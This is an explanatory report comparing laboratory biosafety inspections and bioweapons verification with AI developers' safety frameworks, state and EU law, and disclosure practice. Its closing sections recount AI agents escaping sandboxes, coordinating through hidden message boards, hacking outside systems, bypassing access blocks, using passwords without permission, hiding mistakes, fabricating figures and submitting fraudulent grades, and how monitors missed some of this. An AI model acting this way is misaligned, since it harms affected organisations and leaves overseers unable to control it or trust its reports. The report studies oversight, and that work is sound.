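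The design of inspections may also affect whether staff follow safety rules. Qin, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Best practices for implementing biosafety inspections in a clinical laboratory*, showed 188 laboratory workers in Chengdu, China, pairs of hypothetical inspection systems and asked which one in each pair would make them more willing to follow the rules. Such a survey can help a regulator avoid a system that staff resent, but it measures only what people say they would do. Testing whether a system changes their behavior would require a trial that observes them at work.

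The table shows what each method can test and how far anyone has tried it.

| Method | What it can test | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audits with observation | Whether staff are competent and follow procedures while the auditor is there | In use |
| Drills | Whether staff can respond to an emergency | In use, usually with warning |
| Blind tests | Competence and normal conduct | Tried in clinical laboratories; only an idea for high containment |
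| Door, pressure and equipment logs | Whether equipment works; whether staff follow a few steps of a procedure | Logs in use; AI searches mostly proposed |
| Cryptographic timestamps | Whether anyone has altered a record | Proposed for BSL-4 |
| Cameras | Whether staff wear protective equipment; some actions | Tried at BSL-3 in Taiwan |
| Wastewater tests | Whether a pathogen has escaped or infected someone | In use at Dutch polio facilities |
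| Blood tests | Whether a worker has been exposed | In use, especially after known exposures |
| Surface swabs | Whether contamination remains after work | Tried at BSL-3 in Sierra Leone |
| Near-miss registries | Where procedures fail or staff depart from them | In use in aviation; national system proposed for US laboratories |
| Whistleblower protection | Any failure that an employee recognizes and reports | In US law, with limits |
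| Accreditation | Mostly equipment, documents and management | In use |
| Independent national agency | Nothing by itself; depends on the checks it uses | Separate regulator in Britain; proposed in the United States |

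## Can countries verify the safety of each other's laboratories?

In nearly all the checks described so far, a government inspects the laboratories on its own territory and decides what to publish. Neighboring countries that an escaped virus could reach generally have no right to inspect those laboratories. As the epidemiologist Adejare Atanda wrote in RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), countries do not have to report their BSL-4 laboratories internationally, and no international body has a mandate to collect that information or oversee the laboratories.

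Even the number of BSL-4 laboratories comes from outside researchers. Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblenz, who run the Global BioLabs mapping project, counted 69 in 2023, including some under construction or planned. About three-quarters of the laboratories they mapped are in urban areas. They rely largely on public information, so their map could omit a laboratory that a government has not disclosed.

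Governments could have closed this gap in the pandemic agreement that the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved in May 2025, but they did not. By Atanda's count, the agreement refers only twice to managing biological risks in laboratories. International checks do exist for laboratories that hold the smallpox virus or poliovirus.

### Smallpox inspections

Smallpox has been eradicated, and only two laboratories may keep the virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state research center near Novosibirsk. A 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, requires WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years and publish the reports with sensitive details removed. Independent experts carry out the inspections, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*.

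WHO (2018) gives a full account of a visit to CDC in May 2017. The inspection team spent five days there and used one to inspect the high-containment laboratory, its machinery, the virus store and the hospital unit that would isolate an infected worker. Only two inspectors could enter the long-term store. The team also heard presentations, questioned staff and asked for records such as logbooks and committee minutes. Two representatives of VECTOR attended as observers, but were not present when the team deliberated or delivered its results.

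The inspectors organized the visit around a European agreement on managing biological risks, a forerunner of ISO 35001, but they did not assess whether CDC conformed to it. Instead, they graded each problem by urgency. Priority 1 means an improvement is advisable, priority 2 means the laboratory needs to fix the problem in good time, and priority 3 means it must act immediately.

The team found nothing at priority 3 and concluded that the laboratory met international levels of biosafety and biosecurity. Two of the three priority 2 findings concerned evidence. Trainers had not consistently signed the training records, and the team wanted CDC to review its proof that its methods for inactivating the virus, treating waste and fumigating rooms were effective. Smallpox virus survives in the environment better than Ebola virus does, so a method that works on one may not work on the other. In one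 case, practice seemed better than the paperwork. The written procedure for repairing a torn suit did not clearly tell staff to clean the material before taping it, but staff said they did so anyway.

The team did not see anyone working in the laboratory. WHO usually times its visits for the yearly maintenance shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the rooms, so that inspectors can enter areas that are hard to reach when the virus is in use. Inspectors can examine filters and drains then, but they learn little about how staff behave. An earlier team had recommended that CDC record its staff at work, for example on security cameras. In 2017 the inspectors selected archived video of one transfer of material and found that the transfer followed the written procedure. Because they chose the footage themselves, it was better evidence than a demonstration, but it covered only one event.

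UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency* reported that inspectors concluded after an earlier visit to VECTOR that scientists could safely work with the virus there "provided that current protocols are strictly applied." An inspection during a shutdown can do little to check whether scientists strictly apply those protocols.

Russia and the United States had good reasons to accept inspections. Many other countries wanted them to destroy the smallpox virus, and Grant reported in *WHO punts on smallpox* that pressure from the United States and other developed countries had pushed back a deadline for doing so. Inspections help the two governments argue that they can keep the virus responsibly. Both laboratories also follow the same protocol, and each can send observers to the other. WHO asks for an action plan after a visit, but the laboratory remains responsible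 for safety.

The inspections have continued despite severe political strain. WHO lists visits to VECTOR in October 2023 and November 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Inspectors returned to CDC in April 2026, although a January 2025 presidential order had begun the US withdrawal from WHO. WHO (2026) again reported nothing that needed immediate correction. However, the inspections have not kept to their two-year schedule. WHO lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of four years and eight months that the pandemic may partly explain.

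Inspectors can also visit only the places they know about. In 2014, a researcher helping to clear out a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) storage unit on an NIH campus found several decades-old vials of smallpox virus, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*. Even a perfect inspection of CDC's laboratory would not have revealed the vials. Neither the FDA nor NIH had made one person fully responsible for the storage unit and its contents.

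### Polio certification

Many more laboratories hold poliovirus, because vaccine makers, diagnostic laboratories and researchers still use it. Wild poliovirus types 2 and 3 no longer circulate, but type 1 still spreads in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, wants countries to keep the virus in as few places as possible and to certify those that remain.

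Each government designates the facilities it considers essential and sets up a national authority to audit them, and a global commission of experts must endorse each certificate. In Britain the auditors come from the Health and Safety Executive, and a working group of the global commission approves them, according to *UK National Authority for Containment (UK NAC)*. A facility first obtains a certificate of participation, which admits it to the scheme. It can then seek an interim certificate and finally a full certificate of containment, which confirms that it meets the whole standard.

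The standard, now in its fourth edition, has 158 clauses in 14 groups, covering subjects such as risk assessment, protective equipment and decontamination. Certification also requires high vaccination coverage in the surrounding population and a treatment plant that processes the facility's sewage, so that an escaped virus would spread less easily.

The United States has published unusually detailed audit results. *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities* (2025), by staff of the US authority and their colleagues, describes 16 audits at seven facilities under the standard's third edition. The auditors toured laboratories, interviewed staff and reviewed documents. Because the authority is part of CDC, an external auditor led the certification audits at CDC's own laboratory.

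The auditors recorded 582 findings. Most facilities had expected trouble with the building requirements, but they also struggled with risk assessment, accident investigation and decontamination. By the final on-site audits, the average had fallen to six nonconformities per facility. Only three of the seven facilities had reached that stage under the third edition, so the average may make the group look better than it was. Those three did improve between the document review and the on-site audit. One facility had no nonconformities under the third edition and six under the fourth, so a clean result can depend heavily on which edition of the standard is used.

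American facilities have no legal duty to meet the polio standard. The US authority found that facilities often switched to virus types the scheme did not yet cover instead of adopting the stricter controls. By the end of 2024, the authority had enrolled 20 facilities that held wild type 1 virus or related strains, after they reported their own preliminary containment conditions, but it had not yet audited any facility for its type 1 work. At this stage, the international scheme was relying on facilities' own reports, the same kind of evidence as a domestic compliance report.

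Some checks were simple and useful. The authority asked facilities that reported type 1 vaccine virus to name the exact strains, and found that five of 14 had reported wild strains as vaccine strains, perhaps without knowing it.

The data in the table are from GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026) and are current as of August 3, 2026. The interim column includes expired certificates, and the figures for France and Japan each appear to include one facility twice.

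| Country | Designated facilities | Interim certificate | Full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| France | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| China | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Other 15 countries | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 70 | 12 | 10 |

Only three facilities had full certificates in November 2025, so progress has been fairly quick. GPEI's *Australia, Belgium, Hungary, Canada, France and Indonesia achieve poliovirus containment certification* announced six of the new certificates. But every facility is supposed to have a full certificate by the end of 2026, and 50 of the 70 have not yet reached the interim stage, so the program will almost certainly miss its deadline.

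The global commission can do little to speed up a reluctant government. GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026) records the commission's "deep concern" in November 2025 about three countries. The commission lacked information on containment in the United States, Romania had no national authority to oversee its facility, and none of China's seven facilities had even a certificate of participation. The commission urged all three countries to act.

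Governments accepted the scheme partly because they had spent decades eradicating polio and a laboratory accident could undo some of that work. They also kept much of the control, since they choose the facilities, run the audits and decide whether to write the standard into law. That control made it easier to join, but it also lets a country take part for years without completing an audit.

A certificate also doesn't reliably show whether a country would notice an escape. None of the four Dutch facilities has a full certificate, yet Dutch wastewater testing detected the infected employee in Bilthoven.

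The scheme may have reduced risk most by persuading laboratories to give up the virus. The number of designated facilities fell from 102 in 2018 to 70 in August 2026. South Africa destroyed the infectious material at its only designated facility, which left WHO's African region with none. A laboratory that has destroyed all its poliovirus cannot release it and needs no containment inspections, but the mistakes in American inventories are a reason to check that no virus remains.

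### A safe laboratory and a peaceful one

The smallpox and polio checks are meant to establish whether a laboratory is safe, but arms control inspectors would need to establish whether its purpose is peaceful. A weapons laboratory could have excellent filters, well-trained staff and no accidents, and a dangerously careless laboratory may only be making vaccines. VECTOR itself was once part of the Soviet biological weapons program.

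Inspectors would judge a laboratory's purpose by how much of a pathogen it grows, whether it dries the material into a powder, who pays for the work, and whether its scientists can publish. Much of this evidence is ambiguous. A chamber that turns bacteria into a fine mist, like the one at Texas A&M, can help scientists test a vaccine or develop a weapon.

After a laboratory accident, questions about safety are hard to separate from questions about weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, because an honest accident report would have exposed an illegal weapons program. A country with such a secret has a strong reason to keep safety inspectors out, but refusing an inspection does not prove that a country has a weapons program, since it may be protecting commercial secrets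 or legitimate defensive research.

### Declarations and voluntary visits

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined it, but it has no inspectors and no body to verify compliance. A small support unit at the United Nations handles its administration.

Each year, member states are supposed to exchange declarations called confidence-building measures. A government lists its maximum-containment laboratories, with their location, funding source, floor area and general type of work. If it has none, it states the highest biosafety level in use. It also declares biodefense programs, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and relevant laws. The declarations help other governments see what facilities a country has, but they contain little about how safely people work there.

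Roughly half the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention file their declarations in a typical year. The duty to file comes from decisions at the convention's review conferences, not from the treaty itself, and there is no penalty for missing a year. The convention's support unit collects and circulates the declarations but has no mandate to check them. Many governments do not make theirs public, so outside researchers cannot check those either.

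In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Zakaria and Naik (2025) propose comparing the declarations with what countries already report under WHO's health regulations and a UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction. This could reveal contradictions, such as a laboratory that appears in only one report. But a country's reports all come from its own government, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are true. Zakaria and Naik would also use open sources, which could include scientific papers and satellite images. These sources are more independent, but some delegations have objected to using them.

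Some governments have invited foreign experts to review their practices. In 2013, France held a trial peer review in which other member states examined how it carried out the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2018, Georgia let foreign experts visit the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had accused of secret weapons work. The visitors reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes, but Russia continued to make accusations.

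Voluntary visits can give fair-minded governments useful information and help biosafety staff learn from one another. But the host decides when to invite visitors and what to show them, so a government with something to hide can choose not to invite anyone.

### The Working Group after August 2026

In 2022, the convention's members set up a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group failed to complete a final report in December 2025. The group met again in February and August 2026.

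By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had finished the section on confidence-building measures and nearly finished the list of subjects that future talks on verification might cover. The draft is probably further from completion than the percentage suggests, because the unsettled parts include some of the hardest, such as trade restrictions and whether the new bodies would also need consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that agreement on each part is provisional, so no country has to stand by the parts it accepted if the whole draft fails.

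Even if members adopt the draft, it will not lead directly to inspections. Members have been discussing another working group, open to all of them, to consider what a verification system might look like. *Compliance and verification* (CBW Events, 2025) reports the support unit's estimate that 20 days of meetings a year would cost about $600,000. That is roughly 30% of the convention's annual budget, and verification itself would cost far more.

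The group's tenth session, the last under its current mandate, runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. The convention's annual meeting follows on December 14–16, and a review conference in 2027 will consider the group's report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding."

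### The dispute over binding verification

In the 1990s, member states began negotiating a binding protocol with compulsory declarations and visits. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and could expose defense and commercial secrets. In August 2026, the US delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding."

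The United States has shown more interest in technical tools. During the August session, it held an event with Germany on using AI to help carry out the convention. The event's description on UNODA's session page distinguishes uses that are practical in the near term from those that must wait for more mature models and better data.

Supporters of binding verification argue that a voluntary system lets the countries of greatest concern opt out. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has long called for a legally binding agreement. India proposed in August that any arrangement apply equally to all members, which would prevent powerful countries from inspecting others while exempting themselves. Russia has also called for a return to negotiations on a binding agreement, but a country that supports verification in principle may still object to a particular text.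 CBW Events identifies Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions.

The strongest technical doubts are about what inspectors could find. Zakaria and Naik favor verification but accept that it cannot give a simple yes or no answer, because so much equipment and knowledge has both peaceful and hostile uses. They also warn that checking only BSL-4 laboratories would not be enough, because a weapon could come from a lower-level laboratory or a network of small ones using AI design tools and benchtop DNA synthesizers.

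They propose grading countries on a scale that separates those still building up their controls from those that deliberately break the rules. This would be fairer to a poor country with few trained staff. But a government with a secret program could try to pass for one with a weak administration, so other countries would still have to judge the intentions of a country with a low grade.

In August 2025, delegations broadly agreed that a verification system should begin with national declarations to an international body, which would evaluate them. They were less sure what should happen next, which is when an independent check would have to take place. They also accepted that no system would be perfect. A system that missed some violations could still be worthwhile if it made cheating harder and more expensive.

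Nobody knows how much inspectors would detect, but countries could test it. Some delegations suggested practice visits like those of earlier decades. In a demanding trial, some host laboratories would hide a harmless activity omitted from their declarations, and the organizers would record how often visitors found it. The organizers would also need to record how often visitors wrongly suspected an honest laboratory, since false accusations could damage trust between countries.

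### Reporting accidents across borders

Countries could make progress on safety without first agreeing on how to detect weapons. Atanda proposes an international duty to report laboratory accidents, modeled on the International Health Regulations, which require countries to notify WHO of outbreaks that could spread across borders. With a country's consent, outside experts would also assess its laboratory safety every other year.

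An accident report would give neighboring countries time to prepare, but a government that expects blame or travel restrictions has a reason to stay silent. The duty to report would therefore work best for pathogens that other countries can trace themselves, as Dutch investigators traced the poliovirus in Bilthoven. If laboratories deposited the genetic sequences of their strains with an international body, other countries could look for a match after an unexplained outbreak. Some governments would probably refuse on security grounds, and a match would reveal less about the source if many laboratories hold the strain or it still circulates in nature.

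## What do AI developers report about their safety practices, and who checks it?

AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their own safety, and they now publish a good deal of it. The leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, issue safety policies, reports on individual models and accounts of incidents. Some of these documents have had legal force in California since January 2026. Like a laboratory's compliance reports, these documents describe safeguards and procedures better than daily practice. AI developers largely write the standards they have to meet, which laboratories do not.

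### What developers publish

The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level requires tighter security, measures against misuse, and protections in case the model behaves deceptively during heavy use inside the company. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or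 devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Developers usually release a new model with a report, often called a system card, that describes its test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, from February 2026, announced the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold for that rating. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger remaining after its safeguards is acceptable.

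In its entry for an international reporting scheme, published on the page for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes a network of outside experts who try to provoke harmful behavior from its models. OpenAI also asks employees, in a written policy, to raise good-faith safety concerns.

| Category | Laboratory example | What AI developers publish | What an outsider can conclude |
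|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards installed | Cabinets, filters, alarms | Descriptions of monitors, access controls and isolated test systems | The safeguards probably exist, but may not cover all the work |
| Procedures written | Biosafety plan | Safety framework, incident response plan | What the company has promised |
| Staff and processes in place | Training records, biosafety committee | Advisory groups, expert networks, policies for raising concerns | Who is supposed to decide, but not whether anyone listens to them |
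| Outcomes | Reports of releases | Model test results, incident disclosures | Some real failures, if the company found and published them |

Test results are the strongest of these, because testers can create a dangerous situation and record what the model does, much as engineers test a BSL-4 laboratory by cutting its power. But the result may hold only for the conditions of the test. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A reassuring result for the public product may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in the company's research systems.

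### The law in California, New York and Europe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

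With each new model, the company must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must keep the full versions for five years.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The law does not set up inspections, but it protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

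The law's greatest limitation is that each company chooses what its framework contains. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Companies can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development. An outsider who checked the company's conduct against its framework before and after that change would be using two different standards. A select agent laboratory can also write its own biosafety plan, but the plan has to satisfy a regulator.

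New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. It also gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office will evaluate large developers, and could eventually do more than read their documents.

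The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to send their safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The office can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can therefore check some of a developer's claims directly, although testing a model does not show how the company's staff behave.

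| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reports | Public framework and model reports; summaries of internal risks to the state | Public framework and model reports | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, under the code |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
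| Maximum penalty, including for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Inspection | None | New office will evaluate developers | AI Office can test models and demand documents |
| Enforcement | Attorney general would not confirm or deny any investigation in February 2026 | Not yet in force | Power to fine began in August 2026 |

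The deadlines cover fewer incidents than they appear to. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into a website but hurt nobody, that would probably not count. FSAP's definition of a release is broader in this respect, because an escape counts even if nobody falls ill.

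OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, after its models had hacked another company, it said the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought going further might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for others to compete.

### The first alleged breach of SB 53

Within weeks of California's new AI safety law taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating required special protections against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

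OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that the protections were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in the model, although the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure how well a model can work independently over long periods.

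Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

An outsider can't settle this dispute by checking facts alone, because it depends on how to read a document OpenAI wrote and on tests OpenAI chose. Texas A&M similarly used its own definition when it told CDC that it would count an exposure only once symptoms appeared. CDC could overrule that definition, whereas California's attorney general would have to take OpenAI to court.

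The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed but saw a possible loophole, because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the threshold, but it paused some training and, on September 3, rated a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity.

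### What scored comparisons measure

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 AI companies against a common list of criteria. All 16 had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Eleven of the companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that anyone would need to copy a model.

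The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above C+.

These scores help show which companies have published no policy, but they are weaker evidence of what companies do. A company may protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, or describe excellent safeguards that it applies to only some of its work. OpenAI had the highest score for its public commitments in 2025, and a year later it had to explain why important safeguards had been missing from its tests.

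Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public documents and products. When companies do give reviewers private access, the terms are rarely public, and the company can influence when the review happens, what it covers and what the reviewers publish.

### Safeguards that were not running

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of a gap between a developer's safeguards and its practice, largely because OpenAI published a detailed account. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, planning and carrying out long series of actions themselves. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

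According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used the service as a message board to share passwords and attack methods. By July 11, they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, looking for solutions to the test.

OpenAI had already invested heavily in monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents. A report describing this coverage would have been accurate, but the monitors did not run on the tests in this incident. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Similarly, a laboratory can have a certified safety cabinet while a researcher opens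 the centrifuge outside it, on the bench.

An internal team at OpenAI had also seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their teams rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board.

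OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its most capable models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An early test came on September 20, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The alert may not have been severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply. Even so, the software reacted much faster than the people, which is consistent with the estimates for laboratory fans and airflow alarms.

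OpenAI brought in outside reviewers after the July incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its findings, and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior. OpenAI described the behavior investigation as independent, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had set its terms. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Even honest reviewers could not look for problems outside the period and systems that the company had chosen.

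### How long outsiders waited to hear

The Hugging Face case became public much faster than other cases, partly because the victim itself announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced the activity to its models on July 20 and disclosed this the next day.

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as another message board. The company knew about this but did not disclose it until Reuters reported it in early September. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company explained that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed the EU code, but that the code's deadlines apply to security breaches and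 serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

The Australian case was more serious because it involved a government system. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. It reached a portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent got around repeated blocks and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI said that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

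OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agency that received the email took another five days to alert the national cybersecurity center. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government. OpenAI said it had spent the time before notifying the government "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accepted that the company's procedures were not good enough.

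| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Spring | Weeks before the press reported it | Early September, from Reuters |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 (government) |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | October |
| Hugging Face | July 9–19 | July 19–20 | July 16 (intrusion), July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
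| Access to a public chatbot during training | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | September 25 |

The last case is encouraging because OpenAI detected it almost immediately and published it within five days. It is only one case, though, and it occurred when the company was under intense scrutiny.

### A voluntary system for reporting incidents

On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a regular process for reporting misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from what the developer intended or authorized. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports, and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

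Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case of unexpected model behaviour, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable. This may give victims time to fix a security flaw before attackers hear of it, but it also means the most serious incidents can take the longest to reach the public. The six reports OpenAI published with the framework did not include the Medicare breach, which it had reported to Australia six days earlier.

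Under the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), the regulator learns of a release at once, while the public usually waits for the annual figures. An AI developer could likewise notify a regulator and the victim of an incident at once and publish the details later.

By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. Some would have been hard to detect from the task's final result. In one case, a model concealed its mistakes by altering the summaries it used to continue its work. In another, a model used exposed passwords without permission to look for earnings figures, didn't find any, and made them up.

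OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often its models misbehave. To estimate a rate, a reader would need to know how many tasks the company's agents had attempted and how closely its monitors had examined them. The cluster in May and June may reflect worse models, more testing, or the thorough search after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could find old cases because it had kept its models' logs. A biosafety officer has no similar record from which to count needle sticks that went unreported.

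The 19 cases are also poor evidence that OpenAI is less careful than its competitors, because a company that searches less thoroughly or publishes less will have a shorter list. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened. METR has started to collect cases across the industry, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide what it had done.

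AI models do some of the checking inside the company. When an agent bypassed access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, the model grading its answers did not consistently flag the behavior and marked some of the answers correct. On October 6, another automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Even if a developer truthfully reported that it had graded every test, an outsider would still need to know how often the grader was wrong.

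### The release that OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of results from its internal tests. The model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at telling users what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

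This decision is better evidence of a working safety process than a written promise to test models, because it set back OpenAI's product plans. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, and it announced the decision just before its annual developer conference. A company that ignored its own test results would have been much less likely to do this. But OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious, since the Medicare breach had become public only days earlier and another scandal would have been damaging.

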